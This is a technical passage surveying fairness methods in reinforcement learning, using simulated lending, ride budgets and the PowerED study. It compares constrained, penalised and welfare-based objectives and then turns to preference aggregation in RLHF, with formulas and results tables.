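In the bank example, the tallies of repayments and defaults can grow without limit, so there are infinitely many states and the linear programme does not apply. Wen and colleagues therefore used the constrained cross-entropy method in their experiment. This method draws many candidate policies at random and simulates applicants under each to estimate the profit and the gap. If too few candidates meet the fairness tolerance, it keeps those with the smallest gaps. Otherwise, it keeps the most profitable of those that meet the tolerance. It then draws new candidates similar to those it kept and repeats the process. The search can settle on a policy that is better than similar policies but not the best overall.

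The applicants' starting positions came from FICO data. White applicants were the majority group, and Black, Hispanic and Asian applicants together were the minority group. The tolerance was 0.1. A gap of 0.42 in the table means the groups' average offer rates, discounted over time, differed by 42 percentage points.

| Policy | Return, demographic parity | Gap | Return, equal opportunity | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
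| Group-blind, no requirement | 10.43 | 0.42 | 10.43 | 0.37 |
| Fair, taking dynamics into account | 10.40 | 0.10 | 10.43 | 0.10 |
| Fair, ignoring dynamics | 10.41 | 0.14 | 10.43 | 0.11 |
| Fair, ignoring the applicant's state | 10.00 | 0 | 10.00 | 0 |

Closing three quarters of the gap in offers cost the bank only 0.3 per cent of its return, partly because Wen and colleagues set the interest rate so that the average applicant was profitable. As a result, a bank that gives every applicant the same chance, without looking at anyone's record, earns 96 per cent of the maximum (last row), so perfect parity could not have cost more than 4 per cent in this simulation. In the lottery example, lending to everybody earns almost nothing, so parity costs much more.

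The policy that ignored dynamics checked parity only for applicants' starting positions, as if loans and refusals never changed them, and it missed the tolerance by four points. This result supports modelling the dynamics, but the size of the benefit depends on parameters Wen and colleagues chose by hand, including how much a refusal damages an applicant's prospects.

### Putting a price on the gap

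Larger problems usually call for a neural network as the policy, and training adjusts the network a little at a time. The most common way to add a requirement is to charge the agent for violating it. The agent maximises

$$J(\pi) - \nu\,\big[\text{gap}(\pi)-\varepsilon\big],$$

where ε is the tolerance and ν, the multiplier, is the price of the gap. After each round of training, the designer measures the gap and updates the price:

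$$\nu \leftarrow \max\big\{0,\; \nu + \eta\,[\text{gap}(\pi)-\varepsilon]\big\}.$$

The multiplier ν rises while the gap is above the allowed limit and falls while it is below, at a speed set by η. In *Long-Term Fairness with Unknown Dynamics*, Yin, Raab and colleagues use a version of this rule with an upper limit on ν.

In the lottery example, narrowing the gap by one percentage point costs the lender 0.035 per applicant. The lender therefore accepts the penalty and keeps the full 30-point gap if ν is below 3.5, and closes the gap completely if ν is above 3.5. With a tolerance of 10 points, η = 10 and ν starting at 0, ν rises to 2 and then 4, after which it cycles through 3, 5 and 4 indefinitely. The gap is 30 points when ν is 3 and zero in the other two rounds of each cycle. It averages 10 points, which meets the tolerance, but people who apply when ν is 3 still face the full 30-point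 gap.

A fixed penalty avoids the cycle but makes the remaining gap hard to control. In *Fairness Aware Reinforcement Learning via Proximal Policy Optimization*, La Malfa, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a fixed penalty with two parts, one for the difference in rewards that groups have already received and one for the difference in rewards the agents expect. The penalty produced fairer but less efficient policies than ordinary training did in a simulated hospital and in a berry-collecting game in which half of the players could move only every second turn.

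### Correcting the advantage

Many training methods rely on the advantage of an action, which is how much more return it brings than the policy's average in that state:

$$A(s,a) = Q(s,a) - V(s).$$

Proximal policy optimisation, or PPO, is a widely used method that makes actions with a positive advantage more likely and others less likely, in small steps. Advantage regularisation adds a fairness term, so that training uses

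$$A'(s,a) = A(s,a) + \beta F,$$

where F is negative when the disparity is too wide or growing. If approving an applicant has an advantage of 2 but incurs a penalty of 3, the corrected advantage is −1, and the agent becomes less likely to approve similar applicants. Yu and colleagues (2022) introduced this method for long-term fairness under the name A-PPO. The designer does not have to rewrite the reward, but the correction only steers training and does not guarantee that the final policy meets a given tolerance.

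Xu and colleagues (2024) changed what the agent has to equalise. Their method, ELBERT-PO, compares long-term benefit rates. In lending, a group's rate is

$$B = \frac{S}{D} = \frac{\text{loans to people who would repay}}{\text{people who would repay}},$$

with the top and bottom each added up over the whole horizon before dividing. This avoids the trap in which equal opportunity holds every year but fails overall. To train the policy, one needs to know how B responds to small changes in it:

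$$\nabla B = \frac{1}{D}\nabla S - \frac{S}{D^2}\nabla D.$$

S and D are ordinary sums over time, so standard methods can estimate how each responds to a change in the policy, and the result is again a corrected advantage. The minus sign reveals a weakness, because the agent can also raise the rate by lowering D. Suppose a lender approves 60 of 100 people who would repay, a rate of 60 per cent. If refusal harms the other 40 and 20 of them cease to be creditworthy, the rate rises to 75 per cent without any additional loans.

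### Changing what the agent sees

Rezaei-Shoshtari, Yurchyk and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Reinforcement Learning with Bisimulation Metrics*, leave the training algorithm alone and alter the problem it receives. Two states are bisimilar if they bring the same reward and lead to equivalent states with the same probabilities. A bisimulation metric measures how far two states are from this ideal:

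$$d(s_i,s_j) = |R(s_i)-R(s_j)| + \gamma\,W(s_i,s_j),$$

where W is the distance between the states that are likely to follow. The difference in expected return between the two states can never exceed d. If a designer makes d small for comparable members of two groups, the agent's returns from them must be similar too.

The method, called Bisimulator, compares people at the same rank within their groups. In the three-score example, someone 60 per cent of the way up group A is a middle scorer, who brings the lender 1, while someone at the same rank in group B is a high scorer, who brings 7. The method learns a correction to the reward that narrows this difference. It can also adjust the credit scores that the agent sees, though not the applicants' real chances of repaying. In the lending experiment, it learned to add more points for a repayment by someone in the disadvantaged group and to subtract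 fewer for a default.

Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues describe their target as demographic parity, but their definition compares the decision-maker's returns from each group, which for a bank are profits. A bank can profit equally from two groups without giving them equal numbers of loans, so the theory alone does not show that applicants will be treated more evenly.

### Results on a shared lending task

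Rezaei-Shoshtari and colleagues compared these methods on a version of the lending simulation described earlier, with 10,000 loan decisions per run. The credit gap is the distance between the two groups' score distributions at the end of a run. The ranges are 95 per cent confidence intervals.

| Method | Lender's return | Credit gap | Repayers approved, advantaged group | Repayers approved, disadvantaged group |
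|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, reward only | 3,869 ± 113 | 3.02 | 95% | 42% |
| Equal opportunity at every step | 3,794 ± 100 | 2.71 | 83% | 73% |
| Adjustable multiplier (Lagrangian PPO) | 3,440 ± 237 | 2.52 | 94% | 72% |
| Advantage regularisation (A-PPO) | 3,366 ± 433 | 2.31 | 87% | 84% |
| Long-term benefit rates (ELBERT-PO) | 3,636 ± 101 | 2.28 | 100% | 98% |
| Bisimulation (Bisimulator) | 3,583 ± 54 | 2.24 | 100% | 100% |

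The last two methods nearly eliminated the gap in approvals among people who would repay, and earned 6 to 7 per cent less than PPO. But the chance of repayment in this task depends only on the credit score, so a lender that rejects any score will usually reject some people who would have repaid, and it must approve practically everyone to approve all of them. A lender can do that without a training algorithm, so the task is a weak test of the more elaborate methods.

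In a second version, a hidden trait of the applicant also affected repayment. Bisimulator earned 2,116 and PPO earned 2,013. A fairness requirement cannot raise the best achievable return, so PPO must have failed to find the best policy. DQN, another standard algorithm without a fairness requirement, earned 2,131.

The comparison has other limits. Bisimulator's developers ran it, although they also tuned the competing methods. The methods did not all pursue the same goal, since the multiplier method had to equalise the lender's returns from the two groups, while A-PPO had to equalise approvals among repayers. Small changes to the simulated market can evidently reverse the ranking too. Enforcing equal opportunity at every step left a narrower credit gap here than maximising immediate profit did (2.71 against 3.08), but a wider one in the 100-step simulation that Srinivasan described.

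### Fairness at every step or over the long run?

A requirement on long-run totals does little for people who apply in a year when their group's approval rate is low, as with the bank that swapped its approval rates between two years. *Reinforcement Learning with Stepwise Fairness Constraints* (Deng, Sun and colleagues, 2022) therefore requires parity or equal opportunity at every step, while the agent still plans for the whole horizon.

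The calculation is harder under equal opportunity because the number of people who would repay in the second year depends on who received loans in the first. The numerator and denominator of each group's approval rate are then both unknown, and setting two of these rates equal means multiplying unknowns together, which a linear programme does not allow. The resulting problems are intractable in general. Deng and colleagues used commercial software to find approximate solutions for a market with five credit scores and eight decisions per applicant.

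They prove that the shortfall in reward and the violations of fairness both shrink as the agent learns, roughly in inverse proportion to the cube root of the number of episodes, so halving them takes about eight times as many episodes. The proof assumes that the best fair policy has some chance of taking every action in every state, which excludes a strict cutoff. In their simulation, the method produced smaller violations than a simple penalty did for the same reward. But they set the lender's gains and losses very differently for the two groups, so the result may not carry over to a lender that earns the same from equally risky people.

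Fairness at every step can also leave the underlying inequality in place. A bank can equalise approval rates by setting a different credit-score threshold for each group, while the groups' scores stay as far apart as before. *Striking a Balance in Fairness for Dynamic Systems Through Reinforcement Learning* (Hu, Lear and Zhang, 2024) defines long-term fairness as equal distributions of scores across groups. It measures the gap between the distributions by the Wasserstein distance, which is the average number of points scores would have to move for the distributions to match.

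They prove that a small distance limits the approval gap under any policy whose approval probability changes gradually with the score. If the groups are 20 points apart and each point changes the chance of approval by at most half a percentage point, the approval gap cannot exceed 10 percentage points. The limit does not cover the sharp cutoffs that a profit-maximising lender prefers, because they change the chance of approval from 0% to 100% at a single score.

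Hu and colleagues' algorithm, F-PPO, handles short-term and long-term fairness separately. To promote equal opportunity among recent applicants, it reverses a decision when the opposite one would be fairer and the policy gives the two similar probabilities. To promote long-term fairness, it adjusts the advantage function by penalising any increase in the gap between the groups' scores when recent decisions are unfair, and rewarding any decrease when they are fair.

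In their lending simulation, F-PPO, A-PPO and a bank that applied equal opportunity at every step all kept the short-term gap below 0.1, and all the methods earned similar rewards. They differed clearly only in the distance between scores, which kept falling under F-PPO and kept rising under A-PPO. A-PPO did worst on this measure, behind even PPO. When Hu and colleagues removed the step that reverses decisions, the long-term correction alone could not guarantee short-term fairness. An algorithm that enforces only one of the two requirements can therefore fail to meet the other.

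The poor result for A-PPO conflicts with the table above, where it left a much narrower credit gap than PPO. The two experiments used different settings for the market and the algorithms, and A-PPO's results varied widely between runs. Neither experiment shows how well advantage regularisation works in general.

### Would the decision have been the same for another group?

A policy is counterfactually fair if, at every step, a person would have had the same chance of each action had they belonged to another group. The comparison keeps their past treatment and all other independent influences on them unchanged.

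*A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Zhang, Zeng and colleagues, August 2026) applied the idea to PowerED, a study that aimed to reduce the misuse of opioid painkillers. Each week for 12 weeks, a reinforcement learning agent chose between a short automated call, a longer automated call and a call from a counsellor. Counsellors' time was scarce, and the agent relied partly on patients' reported pain. Earlier research indicates that Hispanic Americans often report fewer pain conditions, possibly for cultural reasons. An agent could treat this as a sign of less need and give them fewer calls from a counsellor.

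The method estimates what each patient would have reported as a member of the other group. Suppose a patient reports a pain level of 4, higher than the level reported by 70 per cent of similar patients in her group. If the same rank in the other group is a level of 6, her counterfactual report is 6. The agent receives both numbers, 4 and 6. A patient from the other group who reported 6 would produce the same pair, so the agent has no basis for treating the two differently. The method repeats the calculation each week, starting from the previous week's counterfactual. It also replaces each reward with an average over the groups.

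Zhang and colleagues tested this on the records of 207 PowerED patients. The table gives the results for ethnicity and sex. Unfairness is the estimated share of decisions that would have changed if the patient had belonged to a different group, and value is the estimated total reward.

| Policy | Unfairness, ethnicity | Value, ethnicity | Unfairness, sex | Value, sex |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses the group | 0.46 | 57.26 | 0.66 | 57.49 |
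| Group-blind | 0.17 | 57.36 | 0.06 | 57.49 |
| Counterfactual method | 0.10 | 57.26 | 0.09 | 57.28 |
| Random choice | 0 | 56.92 | 0 | 57.02 |

Hiding ethnicity removed much of the unfairness, and the new method removed more. Hiding patients' sex worked slightly better than the new method, perhaps because the pain scores revealed little about sex and the method's estimates introduced errors. Zhang and colleagues had to measure unfairness with the same estimated counterfactuals that their method uses, which may make the method look fairer than it is.

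The data provide very little evidence about how much fairness reduces reward, because the best policy in the table beat random choice by less than half a point, while results typically varied by 0.5 to 0.8 points between repetitions. In simulations where the true counterfactuals were known, fairer methods generally obtained less reward.

Whether this comparison is right depends on why the groups differ. Matching patients by rank corrects the error if two groups feel the same pain but report it differently, but it hides a real difference in need if one group is in more pain. The same problem arises in lending. With a single score, matching applicants by their rank within their own group gives each group the same selection rate, so the method amounts to demographic parity and is open to the same objections.

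### Learning when the dynamics are unknown

A bank rarely knows how its decisions will change its applicants, and it can find out only by making decisions about real people. Wen and colleagues suggest that it start by giving everyone the same chance of a loan, which is fair however its decisions affect applicants, and switch to a better policy once it has learned enough. Their guarantee requires at least 460 billion applicants for ten states, ten decisions per applicant, a tolerance of 0.1 and 95 per cent confidence. A real bank might need far fewer because the guarantee covers the worst case, but the guarantee has no practical use at that scale.

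Yin and colleagues' method combines the adjustable multiplier with an exploration bonus and learns throughout. They prove that the total lost reward and the total violation of fairness each grow no faster than the square root of the number of episodes, so the guaranteed limit on the average violation after 10,000 episodes is a tenth of what it was after 100. But the total violation is a net figure, so an episode that is fairer than required can cancel one that is less fair, as in the cycle of 30-point and zero gaps.

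The proof also assumes that rewards and transitions are weighted sums of known features. Yin and colleagues had to train a neural network in advance to find features that roughly fit. They also tested a method with no guarantee, which gives fairness little weight early in an episode and increasing weight later, so the agent can accept some disparity at first to reach a better position.

Yin and colleagues simulated two groups whose members became more or less qualified in response to decisions, using features from a standard data set on American incomes. A policy that balanced immediate accuracy against demographic parity widened the gap between the groups' qualification rates, and its violations of parity grew over time. Both reinforcement learning methods raised qualification rates in both groups, so the methods could later make more correct approvals. The population's response was again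 an assumption. Yin and colleagues acknowledge that only deployment on real people could validate such methods, and that this may be "practically and ethically fraught".

Records of past decisions can replace some of that experimentation. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (Weber, Metevier and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that has recorded how applicants fared after its earlier decisions, such as their savings rates two years later. The paper's algorithm, ELF, uses part of the data to choose a new policy and the rest to test it. The test gives more weight to past decisions that the new policy would be more likely to make than the old one, and produces a cautious estimate of the new policy's effect on the disadvantaged group. If the estimate is below the required level, ELF returns "No Solution Found" instead of a policy.

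For example, a bank might require that the group's average savings rate be at least 5 per cent. If the new policy's estimated average is 6 per cent, with a standard deviation of 8 points, then 400 records give a lower limit of 5.3 per cent and the policy passes. With 100 records, the limit is 4.7 per cent and the policy fails. Small groups will therefore often keep the old policy. This protects them from an untested change, but the old policy may be unfair. The guarantee holds only if conditions have not changed since the bank collected the data, which is less likely when results take two years.

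### How high can the price of fairness be?

The price of fairness is the share of the unconstrained return that a decision-maker gives up to meet a requirement. It was 0.3 per cent in Wen and colleagues' simulation and 27 per cent in the lottery example. Valdrighi and colleagues' algorithm, which also had to cope with missing repayment data, gave up about 60 per cent. Jabbari and Wang study the worst case over all possible markets:

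$$\text{PoF} = \max_{\text{markets}}\left(1-\frac{\text{best fair return}}{\text{best return}}\right).$$

The fairness requirement is that the groups' mean scores differ by no more than α after the lender's decisions. As α approaches zero, the share of reward the lender loses by meeting this requirement in a single round approaches 100 per cent in the worst case.

For example, suppose everyone in group B has a score of 600 and a 25 per cent chance of repaying. Group A is the same, except that one person in 100 scores 800 and repays 95 per cent of the time, and another one in 100 scores 400 and almost never repays. The groups have equal mean scores, and the lender profits only from the 800 scorers. With the score changes used earlier, lending to them raises A's mean by 0.64 points. If the rule allows no gap between the means, the lender's best option is to refuse everybody, so it loses all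 its profit and no one in either group is better off. If a gap of 0.1 points is allowed, the lender can approve about one in six of the 800 scorers and loses 84 per cent of its profit.

Jabbari and Wang prove that a fairness requirement can reduce the agent's reward very little over many rounds, but only under demanding conditions. In one version of the proof, suppose scores run from 0 to 100 and group A starts with a 10-point advantage among the people worth lending to. The chance that those people default must then be only a small fraction of 10 per cent. By comparison, even high scorers in the three-score example default 5 per cent of the time. When the conditions are met, the proof guarantees that the gap will shrink by at least 5 points, but not that it will close.

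A second version drops the limit on defaults and reduces the reward given up for fairness to zero, but the lender must lend to each person many times before adjusting their score. With a gain of 75 points for a repayment, a loss of 150 for a default and 100 rounds, this condition requires more than 5,000 loans to the same borrower in each round. The simulation did well under weaker conditions, so a patient lender may do better than the proofs guarantee.

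## Can the objective be changed instead of constrained?

A constraint limits how far an agent may pursue its objective but leaves the objective unchanged. A designer can also question the objective itself. An agent that adds up rewards treats a gain to one group as full compensation for an equal loss to another, which is already a view about how benefits should be distributed. Fan, Peng and colleagues (2022) point out in *Welfare and Fairness in Multi-objective Reinforcement Learning* that maximising the sum favours a policy that gives one person 10 and another nothing over one that gives both 4.

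### Four ways to combine outcomes

A welfare function combines the outcomes of several groups into one number to be maximised. If the groups' outcomes are u₁ to uₙ, four common choices are

$$\text{sum: } \sum_i u_i \qquad \text{product: } \prod_i u_i \qquad \text{minimum: } \min_i u_i \qquad \text{generalised Gini: } \sum_i w_i\,u_{(i)}.$$

The product, also called Nash welfare after the mathematician John Nash, measures proportional changes, so raising an outcome from 1 to 2 counts as much as raising another from 10 to 20. Maximising the minimum, or maximin, depends only on the worst-off group's outcome. The generalised Gini function sorts the outcomes from worst to best and assigns them weights that decrease in that order. Reuel and Ma note that this function equals the minimum when the worst-off group has all the weight.

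Under the Pigou-Dalton principle, which economists use to compare objectives, moving some benefit from a better-off person to a worse-off one is an improvement if the total stays the same and the two don't swap ranks. Such a transfer leaves the sum unchanged but increases both the product and the generalised Gini function.

### The ride budget under three objectives

The example of the public defender's office with 100 dollars for rides to court shows how much the choice matters. Each ride adds 0.1 expected appearances and costs 5 dollars for a nearby client or 20 dollars for a distant one. Suppose each group has at least 20 clients who need a ride. Let u be the expected number of appearances the rides add in each group.

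| Objective | Nearby rides | Distant rides | Appearances added, nearby | Appearances added, distant | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 20 | 0 | 2.0 | 0 | 2.0 |
| Product | 10 | 2.5 | 1.0 | 0.25 | 1.25 |
| Minimum | 4 | 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

If the office spends x dollars on nearby clients, it adds 0.02x appearances among them and 0.005(100 − x) among distant clients. The product of these gains is largest when x is 50, so the office spends 50 dollars on each group. It can average 2.5 distant rides by buying two with one budget and three with the next. The split would be the same if a distant ride cost 40 dollars, because changing the price multiplies every product by the same amount. The smaller gain is largest when both groups gain equally, which takes 20 dollars for nearby clients and 80 for distant ones.

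Maximising the generalised Gini function here produces one of two allocations, with no compromise between them. Moving a dollar to the distant clients takes four times as much benefit from the nearby clients as it gives to the distant ones. The office therefore buys 20 nearby rides if the worst-off group's weight is less than four times the other group's, and four rides for each group if it is more.

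Giving distant rides more weight in a sum works even less well. With a weight of three, nearby clients still get everything, and with a weight of five, distant clients do. Fan and colleagues describe a delivery company with the same problem. When its engineers raise the reward for deliveries to neglected places, the agent starts to neglect other places.

A formula from computer networking, α-fairness, offers a gradual choice. It adds up

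$$\frac{u_i^{1-\alpha}}{1-\alpha},$$

or the logarithm of u when α is 1. Setting α to 0 gives the sum, 1 gives the same policy as the product, and very large values approach the minimum. With α at 0.5, the office buys 16 nearby rides and one distant ride, for a total of 1.7 appearances. With α at 2, it buys on average 6.7 and 3.3, for a total of 1.0.

The answer also depends on what the designer counts as an outcome. Suppose each group has 20 clients, who would appear 70 per cent of the time without help. If u is the group's total number of appearances instead of the number the rides add, both groups start at 14, and the product is largest when all 20 rides go to nearby clients. The gap between the groups is always small relative to 14, so maximising the product is almost the same as maximising the sum. Maximising the minimum still gives four rides to each group. An agency that adopts Nash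 welfare because it sounds fair could therefore end up with the same policy it was trying to replace.

### Why these objectives are harder to plan for

Standard reinforcement learning computes the value of a state as the immediate reward plus the discounted value of the next state. This recursion relies on the return being a sum. In a sum, past rewards add the same amount to every option, so the agent can ignore them when choosing its next action.

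With a welfare function, past rewards can change the best choice. *Inference-Time Policy Alignment for Fair Reinforcement Learning* (Siddique, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two groups have so far received rewards of 10 and 2, and the agent can give one more unit to either. With generalised Gini weights of 2 for the worse-off group and 1 for the other, giving the unit to the second group yields a welfare of 2 × 3 + 10 = 16, while giving it to the first yields 2 × 2 + 11 = 15. If the groups had instead received 2 and 10, the first group should get the unit. The state of the world can be the same in both cases, and in that case a policy that depends only on the present state must get one of them wrong.

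The remedy is to add the running totals to the state and to reward the agent at each step for the increase in welfare,

$$\tilde r = W(R+r) - W(R),$$

where R holds the totals so far and r the new rewards. In the example, welfare starts at 14, so the two choices earn 2 and 1. These increases add up to the final welfare, and ordinary methods apply again. The cost is a much larger problem. If each of two groups can have any total from 0 to 100, every original state becomes 10,201 states.

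When outcomes depend on chance, a designer must also decide whether to maximise the welfare of average outcomes or the average welfare of actual ones. Suppose an office has one ride to give, tosses a coin between two clients, and measures welfare as the product of the rides each receives. On average each client gets half a ride, so the welfare of the average outcome is 0.25. But after any toss, one client has a ride and the other has none, so the average welfare of actual outcomes is zero.

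The welfare of average outcomes is easier to maximise. *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning* (2022) does this with welfare defined as the product of those averages. Its unknowns are how often the agent takes each action in each state, as in Wen and colleagues' linear programme, so an efficient solver can find the best policy. That policy may need to randomise, as the coin toss does, but it doesn't need a record of who has received what.

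Fan and colleagues argue for maximising the average welfare of actual outcomes, because a policy should not count as fair if it is unfair every time it is used. They show that this can require memory. In their example, one of n people, chosen at random, receives one unit, and the agent must then give one unit to everyone except one person of its choice. An agent that remembers who got the first unit leaves that person out, so everyone ends up with one unit. An agent without memory picks the right person only one time in n and otherwise leaves somebody with nothing. With ten people, its average Nash welfare (the geometric mean) is 0.1 instead of 1.

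No efficient algorithm can come arbitrarily close to the best average Nash welfare in every problem, unless P = NP. This holds even without randomness, because allocating indivisible items one at a time is already this hard.

### Two algorithms

Fan and colleagues' own method, Welfare Q-learning, settles for a good policy. For each state and action it stores a list of the future rewards that each person can expect, and it then chooses the action that maximises

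$$W\big(R_{\text{so far}} + \gamma^{c}\,Q(s,a)\big),$$

where c is the number of steps taken and Q is the stored list. People who have received little so far therefore get priority. The stored estimates provably settle down, but not necessarily to those of the best policy.

In a test on a simulated taxi that could carry one passenger at a time and earned a separate reward for each route, Welfare Q-learning achieved the highest Nash welfare of the four methods and the second-highest total reward. Optimising the best weighted sum of the rewards gave the highest total but the lowest Nash welfare, because no set of weights made the taxi serve every route. An agent that used the same estimates as Welfare Q-learning but ignored past rewards did worse than it on both measures. Learning slowed as the number of routes grew.

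Siddique and colleagues start from an agent already trained to maximise a sum. They train a second, smaller network to estimate how much each action would add to welfare, and use it to shift the first agent's choices during deployment. They describe their goal as the welfare of average outcomes, but the reward they derive maximises average welfare. They compared this method with training on the generalised Gini function from the start, using three standard algorithms. In one test, the agent harvested four crops that regrew at different rates.

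| Algorithm and objective | Total reward | Reward from the least-harvested crop |
|---|---|---|
| PPO, sum | 700 | 0.01 |
| PPO, sum, adjusted in use | 804 | 0.03 |
| PPO, generalised Gini | 483 | 52.12 |
| A2C, sum | 600 | 0.01 |
| A2C, generalised Gini | 614 | 0.00 |
| DQN, sum | 530 | 0.09 |
| DQN, generalised Gini | 619 | 0.05 |

Training PPO on the new objective greatly helped the neglected crop but reduced the total by 31 per cent. Training A2C and DQN on the same objective left the crop with practically nothing, so a fairer objective does not ensure that an algorithm will find a policy that achieves it. Adjusting the trained PPO agent did little for the neglected crop but raised the total, which means that the original agent had not found the best policy even for maximising the total.

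The adjustment worked better in a simulation of two endangered species, sea otters and the abalone they eat, where it produced the highest population for the worse-off species. But neither test involves people, whose responses to decisions are much harder to simulate.

### Spending a fixed amount on the disadvantaged group

A lender can also pursue the disadvantaged group's progress directly. Liu and colleagues propose this as an alternative to parity and equal opportunity. The lender maximises the rise in group A's mean credit score and gives up no more than a set amount of profit, δ:

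$$\max_{\tau_A}\ \Delta\mu_A(\tau_A) \quad \text{subject to} \quad U_{\max}-U(\tau)\le\delta.$$

The solution is again a cutoff score. The lender approves applicants from the highest score down until it has used up δ or another loan would lower the group's mean.

In the three-score example, maximising profit raises group A's mean by 25.1 points. A lender willing to give up 80 in profit per 100 applicants can also approve ten low scorers, at an expected loss of 8 each, which raises the gain to 25.9 points. In the altered example, where low scorers repay only 25 per cent of the time, the lender approves none of them, however large δ is, and so avoids the harm that demographic parity can do there.

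The rule doesn't take group B into account, so it gives the lender no reason to refuse B's applicants, but it also doesn't guarantee that the gap will close. Its weakness is that the lender must predict how loans affect borrowers. If low scorers repay 60 per cent of the time rather than the predicted 70, each loan lowers the borrower's score by 15 points on average, and the lender pays to make the group worse off. Somebody must also choose δ, and a lender free to set it would choose zero.

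### Levelling down

Philosophers have long objected to equality as a goal in itself because one can achieve it by making the better-off worse off, without helping anyone. Several fairness requirements in lending allow this. For example, a lender can meet demographic parity by refusing loans to group B's middle scorers.

In *Group Fairness in Reinforcement Learning via Multi-Objective Rewards*, Blandin and Kash (2024) observed levelling down in a small simulated market with two lending decisions, three credit levels and a lender with limited cash. They tested three versions of the market, which differed in how loans and refusals affected the groups' scores. One policy maximised profit while keeping the average scores of initially qualified applicants in the two groups within 0.05 of each other. In all three versions, this policy left both groups with lower scores than maximising profit alone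 did.

Their alternative combines three aims in the reward. Over a whole run, it amounts to

$$\lambda_D\,(\text{profit}) + \lambda_Q\,(Y_A+Y_B) - \lambda_F\,|Y_B-Y_A|,$$

where Y is a group's accumulated credit score and the λs are weights. Take scores of 5 for group A and 8 for group B, and leave profit aside. If both fairness weights are 1, these scores are worth 13 − 3 = 10, while lowering both groups to 4 is worth only 8. But if the weight on the gap is 2, the original scores are worth 7, and the agent prefers to lower everyone to 4. If the weight on total scores is 2 instead, the agent will let A fall from 5 to 4 as long as B rises from 8 to 12.

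Equal weights avoid both problems because

$$Y_A+Y_B-|Y_B-Y_A| = 2\min(Y_A,Y_B).$$

The agent then maximises profit plus a multiple of the worse-off group's score. It gives up profit only if doing so raises that score enough to make up for the loss, so the disadvantaged group can't end up below where profit maximisation would have left it. Blandin and Kash's proof uses average scores, but the reward penalises the gap in each run. Where luck makes the gap vary, the guarantee may not hold exactly, for the same reason that the coin toss had two different values.

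In the simulations, giving all three aims equal weight raised both groups' scores in every version of the market. In one version, repaying a loan lowered a disadvantaged borrower's score, perhaps because it exhausted the borrower's savings, so the lender's and borrower's interests conflicted. Equal weights cost less profit in that version than any other tested policy that improved both groups' scores and narrowed the gap. Maximising the minimum with no weight on profit also helped the disadvantaged group but cost the lender much more. The method needs an agreed measure of how well each group is doing, and Blandin and Kash's guarantees cover only two groups.

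One can also forbid levelling down. *Fair Policy Learning under Bipartite Network Interference* (2026), a paper on environmental policy, minimises the gap between groups but considers only Pareto-optimal policies, where no group can gain unless another loses. With the ride budget, this rule excludes buying no rides, even though that would be perfectly equal, and selects four rides for each group.

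The paper adds that this ensures the policy does no harm, which is true only in a limited sense. Buying 20 nearby rides is also Pareto optimal, and an office that switches from that policy to four rides for each group takes 1.6 expected appearances from nearby clients to give 0.4 to distant ones. This isn't levelling down, since the distant clients gain, but a person who rejects levelling down can still object that the nearby clients lose four times as much as the distant ones gain. Respondents to Chohlas-Wood and colleagues' survey wanted about half of the rides to go to the group that lived farther away, which matches the split that maximising the minimum gives here, although they were not choosing among these numbers.

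### Showing decision-makers a menu

Several of these objectives require someone to choose numbers, such as α, δ or a set of weights, and few officials could say in advance what those numbers should be. Cimpean, Orzan and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness-Aware Reinforcement Learning (FAReL)*, therefore train an agent to find many policies that balance performance and fairness differently. The people responsible then compare what each policy achieves and pick one. The table of ride budgets offers a similar choice on a small scale.

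FAReL records decisions and, where possible, whether they were correct. It uses this history to calculate group measures, such as the gap in selection rates, and individual measures, which check whether similar people receive similar treatment. Cimpean and colleagues tested it on simulated hiring, with applicants based on Belgian population statistics, and on simulated checks for credit card fraud.

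In hiring, even policies trained only to build a strong team produced almost no gap between men and women, and the agent could keep group fairness high with only a minor loss in performance. Individual fairness was harder to achieve, and policies that did well on one measure of it tended to do badly on the other. In fraud detection, where true fraud rates differed between continents, the policies on the menu differed much more than in hiring, and those that prioritised performance did worse on one of the group measures.

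These results support looking at the options before fixing a weight, since the conflict people expect may be small in one setting and large in another. But a menu of options shows only the measures its designers included. The fraud results also changed with how far back the agent's history went and how it judged two customers to be similar, and stakeholders might never think to ask about either.

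### When a language model learns from averaged preferences

Developers of language models face the same choice of objective when users disagree. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce answers with a high predicted reward. The usual method trains a single reward model on everyone's comparisons.

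*MaxMin-RLHF* (Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) showed that training a model on a single reward pooled across raters can leave a minority's preferences unmet. In its experiment with film reviews, a majority of raters wanted positive reviews and a minority wanted short ones. The trained model wrote very positive reviews but did not keep them short. The paper also proved that the pooled reward must differ from a group's own reward by an amount that grows as the group's preferences become more distinctive and its share of raters shrinks. Its remedy is to sort raters into groups by their choices, learn a reward for each group, and maximise the lowest of these rewards.

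Later work has shown that pooling does not always favour the majority. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, explain that, under ideal conditions, the pooled reward ranks answers as a Borda count would, by how often each beats a randomly chosen alternative. Suppose 60 per cent of raters rank the answers A, B, C and the other 40 per cent rank them B, C, A. Answer A beats each rival 60 per cent of the time. B beats A only 40 per cent of the time but always beats C, so it wins 70 per cent of the time on average and gets the highest reward, although most raters prefer A. If A and B were the only answers, A would win. Pooling therefore tends to favour an answer that most people find acceptable, if there is one, and otherwise the majority's choice.

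The pooled reward may not even serve the average user well. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, compare the best average satisfaction that a model could achieve with what a training method delivers in the worst case. Standard RLHF can fall far short, and in some settings the shortfall has no limit. A method called Nash learning from human feedback, which looks for answers that hold up best in direct comparison with any rival's, has the best worst-case guarantee. (Its name refers to Nash's theory of games, not to Nash welfare.)

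Fairer objectives also need more information from each rater. Halpern and colleagues compare an answer worth 2 to every user with one worth 3 to half the users and 1 to the rest. Both answers have the same total value, but the first has the higher product of users' values. If each rater makes only one comparison, however, a population indifferent between two answers gives the same data as one that is strongly and evenly split, so no method can tell which answer has the higher product or minimum. Under mild conditions, two comparisons per rater are enough.

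*What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (2026) reports that methods designed to respect diverse preferences have not yet reached widely available models. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) reports that such a method can take account of many groups during training and still select a single answer where several would have been acceptable.

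## What does the law say about profit-maximising decisions that disadvantage a group?

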